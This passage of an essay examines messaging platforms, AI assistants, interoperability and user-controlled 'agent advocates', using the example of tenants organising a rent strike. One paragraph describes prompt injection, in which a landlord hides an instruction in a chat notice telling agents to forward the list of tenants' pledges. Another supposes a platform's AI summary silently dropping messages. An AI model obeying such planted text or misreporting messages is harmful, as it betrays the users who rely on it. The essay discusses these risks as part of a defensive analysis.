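However, the ban didn't cut anyone off from ChatGPT, which has its own app and website. It only added a small obstacle. Roberts's work on Chinese censorship suggests that small obstacles stop most people, but her subjects were looking for news, and a person who already relies on ChatGPT has a strong reason to open another app. The Commission's case concerns a risk to competition and doesn't show that WhatsApp users consulted fewer assistants after January. Meta's commercial interest is enough to explain the ban, without assuming that it wanted to control what people read.

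The order also leaves Meta AI with an advantage that matters more to the tenants than the fee. A rival assistant on WhatsApp is a contact and sees only what people send it, while Meta's AI can summarise unread messages within the chat. Ben may read Meta's summary every morning out of habit, but he would forward a message to ChatGPT only if he already suspected something.

### Russia's national messenger

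The Russian state has deliberately pushed people towards one messenger. In June 2025, President Vladimir Putin signed a law creating a national messenger connected to government services, and the government chose Max, made by the technology company VK. Since September 2025, sellers have had to install Max on new phones and tablets. Schools have moved their chats with parents onto it. Max is also among the approved services that can keep working when the authorities cut off mobile internet in a region, as they have often done during drone attacks.

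In the model, these measures make Max more valuable and easier to use, while the restrictions on WhatsApp and Telegram make those apps less valuable and harder to use. A mother who distrusts Max still needs it to learn that her son's class finishes early, and once she has it, her friends have one more reason to join. At launch, Max also lacked end-to-end encryption and included an AI assistant, GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber. The state therefore has influence over the app, its assistant and the rules for competing apps. If Ana lived in Moscow, consulting a second assistant inside Max would not give her a check independent of the government.

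Even so, the Russian market hasn't tipped completely. According to audience figures for June 2026, the daily audiences of Max, Telegram and WhatsApp added up to about 128 million users over the age of 12, slightly more than the number of Russians that old, so some people must open at least two of the three every day. They have kept a second channel through a year of official pressure, though many may have added Max only because they had to.

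Russia's example also complicates the lesson of the European Commission's WhatsApp case. The Commission could reopen WhatsApp because European law lets a public authority tell a messaging service which rivals to admit. That power helps people who fear the company, but a different government could use similar powers to keep rivals out, so people who fear their government would want an independent court and a free press to check such orders.

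### Rival models are easy to switch between

The best evidence against lock-in comes from the market for AI models. Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examines usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to models from many companies. Developers took up new models quickly, and usage settled within weeks. Some releases mostly drew requests away from competing models, while others brought in new demand. Many apps used several models at once.

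Developers on OpenRouter are the people most likely to use several models, because they chose a marketplace that offers many and can switch between them by changing a line of code. Ordinary users seem to do this much less. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in December 2025 that fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users also visited another major assistant. A tenant's app might therefore use four models while the tenant consults only one assistant.

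The leading AI model also changes often. In less than four weeks in late 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and each took first place on some of the main tests. A company with rivals this close can't let its assistant become noticeably worse. Free alternatives also limit what companies can do. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. If every vendor became untrustworthy at once, people could still use a model that was nearly as good and that no vendor could alter remotely.

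The market for AI assistants doesn't tip the way the market for messengers does, because an assistant's value to each user hardly depends on s in the model. ChatGPT answers Ben's question about the lease equally well whether or not Carla uses it. A paid subscription, the assistant that came with the phone, or two years of stored conversations can still discourage people from switching, but Ben can decide to switch anyway without persuading anyone else.

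This competition protects the tenants less than it seems to, because Ana's message can only reach Ben through a channel they both use. Ten vendors might share the market for models equally while all forty households use one messenger. The messenger's owner could then drop Ana's pledge from every summary, even if it switched to a different vendor's model each month. A model on Ben's laptop can explain his lease, but he can't use it to find out what Carla has decided unless her message reaches him. Splitting the households among four messengers wouldn't help either if all four bought their summaries from the same AI company.

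AI companies are also trying to host conversations between people. In November 2025, OpenAI added group chats to ChatGPT, in which up to 20 people can talk to each other with the assistant present. If such chats catch on, assistants will gain the network effect they now lack, and users will no longer be able to switch vendors without the rest of their group.

### Connecting messengers to each other

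*Interoperability* means that users of one service can reach users of another, as they already can with email and telephone calls. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires it of messengers that belong to *gatekeepers*, companies the European Commission designates because so many businesses depend on them to reach customers. The Commission designated WhatsApp in September 2023. If another messenger asks, WhatsApp must let individual users of the two services exchange text messages, pictures and files. The requirement expanded to group chats two years after the designation, and expands to voice and video calls four years after it. Gatekeepers must preserve the level of security, including end-to-end encryption.

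Interoperability could stop a market from tipping. If Signal users in the building where costs ran from 0 to 12 could reach everyone on WhatsApp, Signal would be worth 10 to each household however many others deleted it. The 17% of households with costs above 10 would still delete it, but their leaving would not cause others to leave.

Few people have used the feature so far. Meta announced the first connections in Europe in November 2025, about twenty months after its duties began, with two little-known apps called BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal and Threema, the established apps that privacy-minded people might move to, had refused to connect, arguing that it would lower their standards, partly because WhatsApp could learn who was writing to whom. So the law has given Ana the right to write to WhatsApp users from another app if both sides opt in, but she can't do so from Signal or Threema,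 the alternatives she is most likely to have heard of.

Slow take-up in the first years doesn't prove that interoperability between messengers is a bad idea, and group chats matter most for coordination. But interoperability is not the same as redundancy. Suppose each of two messengers has a 30% chance of withholding a message, independently of the other. If Ana sends Ben her proposal separately on both, there is a 9% chance that neither copy arrives. If she sends it from one messenger to Ben's account on the other, either can withhold it, and the chance of failure is 51%. Interoperability lets people leave a dominant messenger without losing their contacts, but it could also persuade them that they don't need a second app. Neither interoperability nor encryption prevents an AI from summarising Ana's message once it is on Ben's phone.

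Although WhatsApp is subject to the Digital Markets Act, the Commission used the EU's ordinary ban on abusing a dominant position to bring its case over the AI assistants excluded from the app, as Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* points out. Each company shut out in future may therefore have to wait for a new investigation.

### An agent that works for the user

Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar (2025) propose a different remedy in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They expect AI agents to handle much of what people do online. They argue that if the companies that dominate search, messaging and shopping run those agents, surveillance and lock-in will increase. They instead want people to have *agent advocates*, agents that users control and that protect their choices. This would require public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open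 standards for interoperability and safety, and rules that stop platforms from shutting such agents out.

An advocate could read the original messages in each of Ben's apps, which he rarely does himself, and tell him that WhatsApp's summary listed twelve pledges when there were twenty-five. It would check every day, whether or not he suspected a problem. It would also make a second app easier to keep using, so more tenants might have one.

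The security objection is serious because an agent that can read Ben's messages and act for him gives an attacker one target instead of several. The agent is also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a text that the agent will read. The landlord could post a harmless-looking notice in the chat with a hidden instruction for every agent to forward the list of pledges, and developers have no reliable way to prevent this. Ben could reduce the danger by letting his advocate read and compare messages but not send any. It could still mislead him, but it couldn't call off the strike in his name or send the list to the landlord.

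If forty households used the same advocate, they would again have a single intermediary, even if it was meant to be loyal. The proposal works best if people run different advocates, which depends on standards open enough for small developers to use.

Cost is a weaker objection to an advocate that only reads messages than to one that also acts. Four hundred messages of thirty words each come to about 16,000 tokens, which an advocate could read for about five cents at $3 per million tokens. An agent that browses, fills in forms and checks its own work uses far more tokens. Funding is a larger worry, because a company that gives Ben a free advocate has to earn the money somewhere, and if it earns it from landlords, Ben has another platform agent. Public funding would avoid that, but many people would hesitate to let a state-funded agent read their messages.

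Platforms also have an interest in keeping such agents out. An agent that reads the original messages makes the platform's summary less valuable, and one that shops for the user bypasses the advertisements. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI agent that shopped on its site for customers. Amazon argued that the agent was disguised as an ordinary browser and put customers' data at risk, while Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. Both could be partly right, since platforms need to keep out fraudulent software, which may request the same access as an agent working for the user.

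Access is likely to be harder to secure on phones, because an advocate that compares several apps needs permission from the operating system. In July 2026 the Commission specified how Google must open Android to rival assistants, including the permissions they need to act in other apps. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has appealed and asked the court for temporary relief. The dispute is partly about whether such access would endanger users' privacy. Google has an interest in the answer because its own assistant already has deep access to Android. Ben has an interest too, because any assistant he let in could read his messages from Ana.
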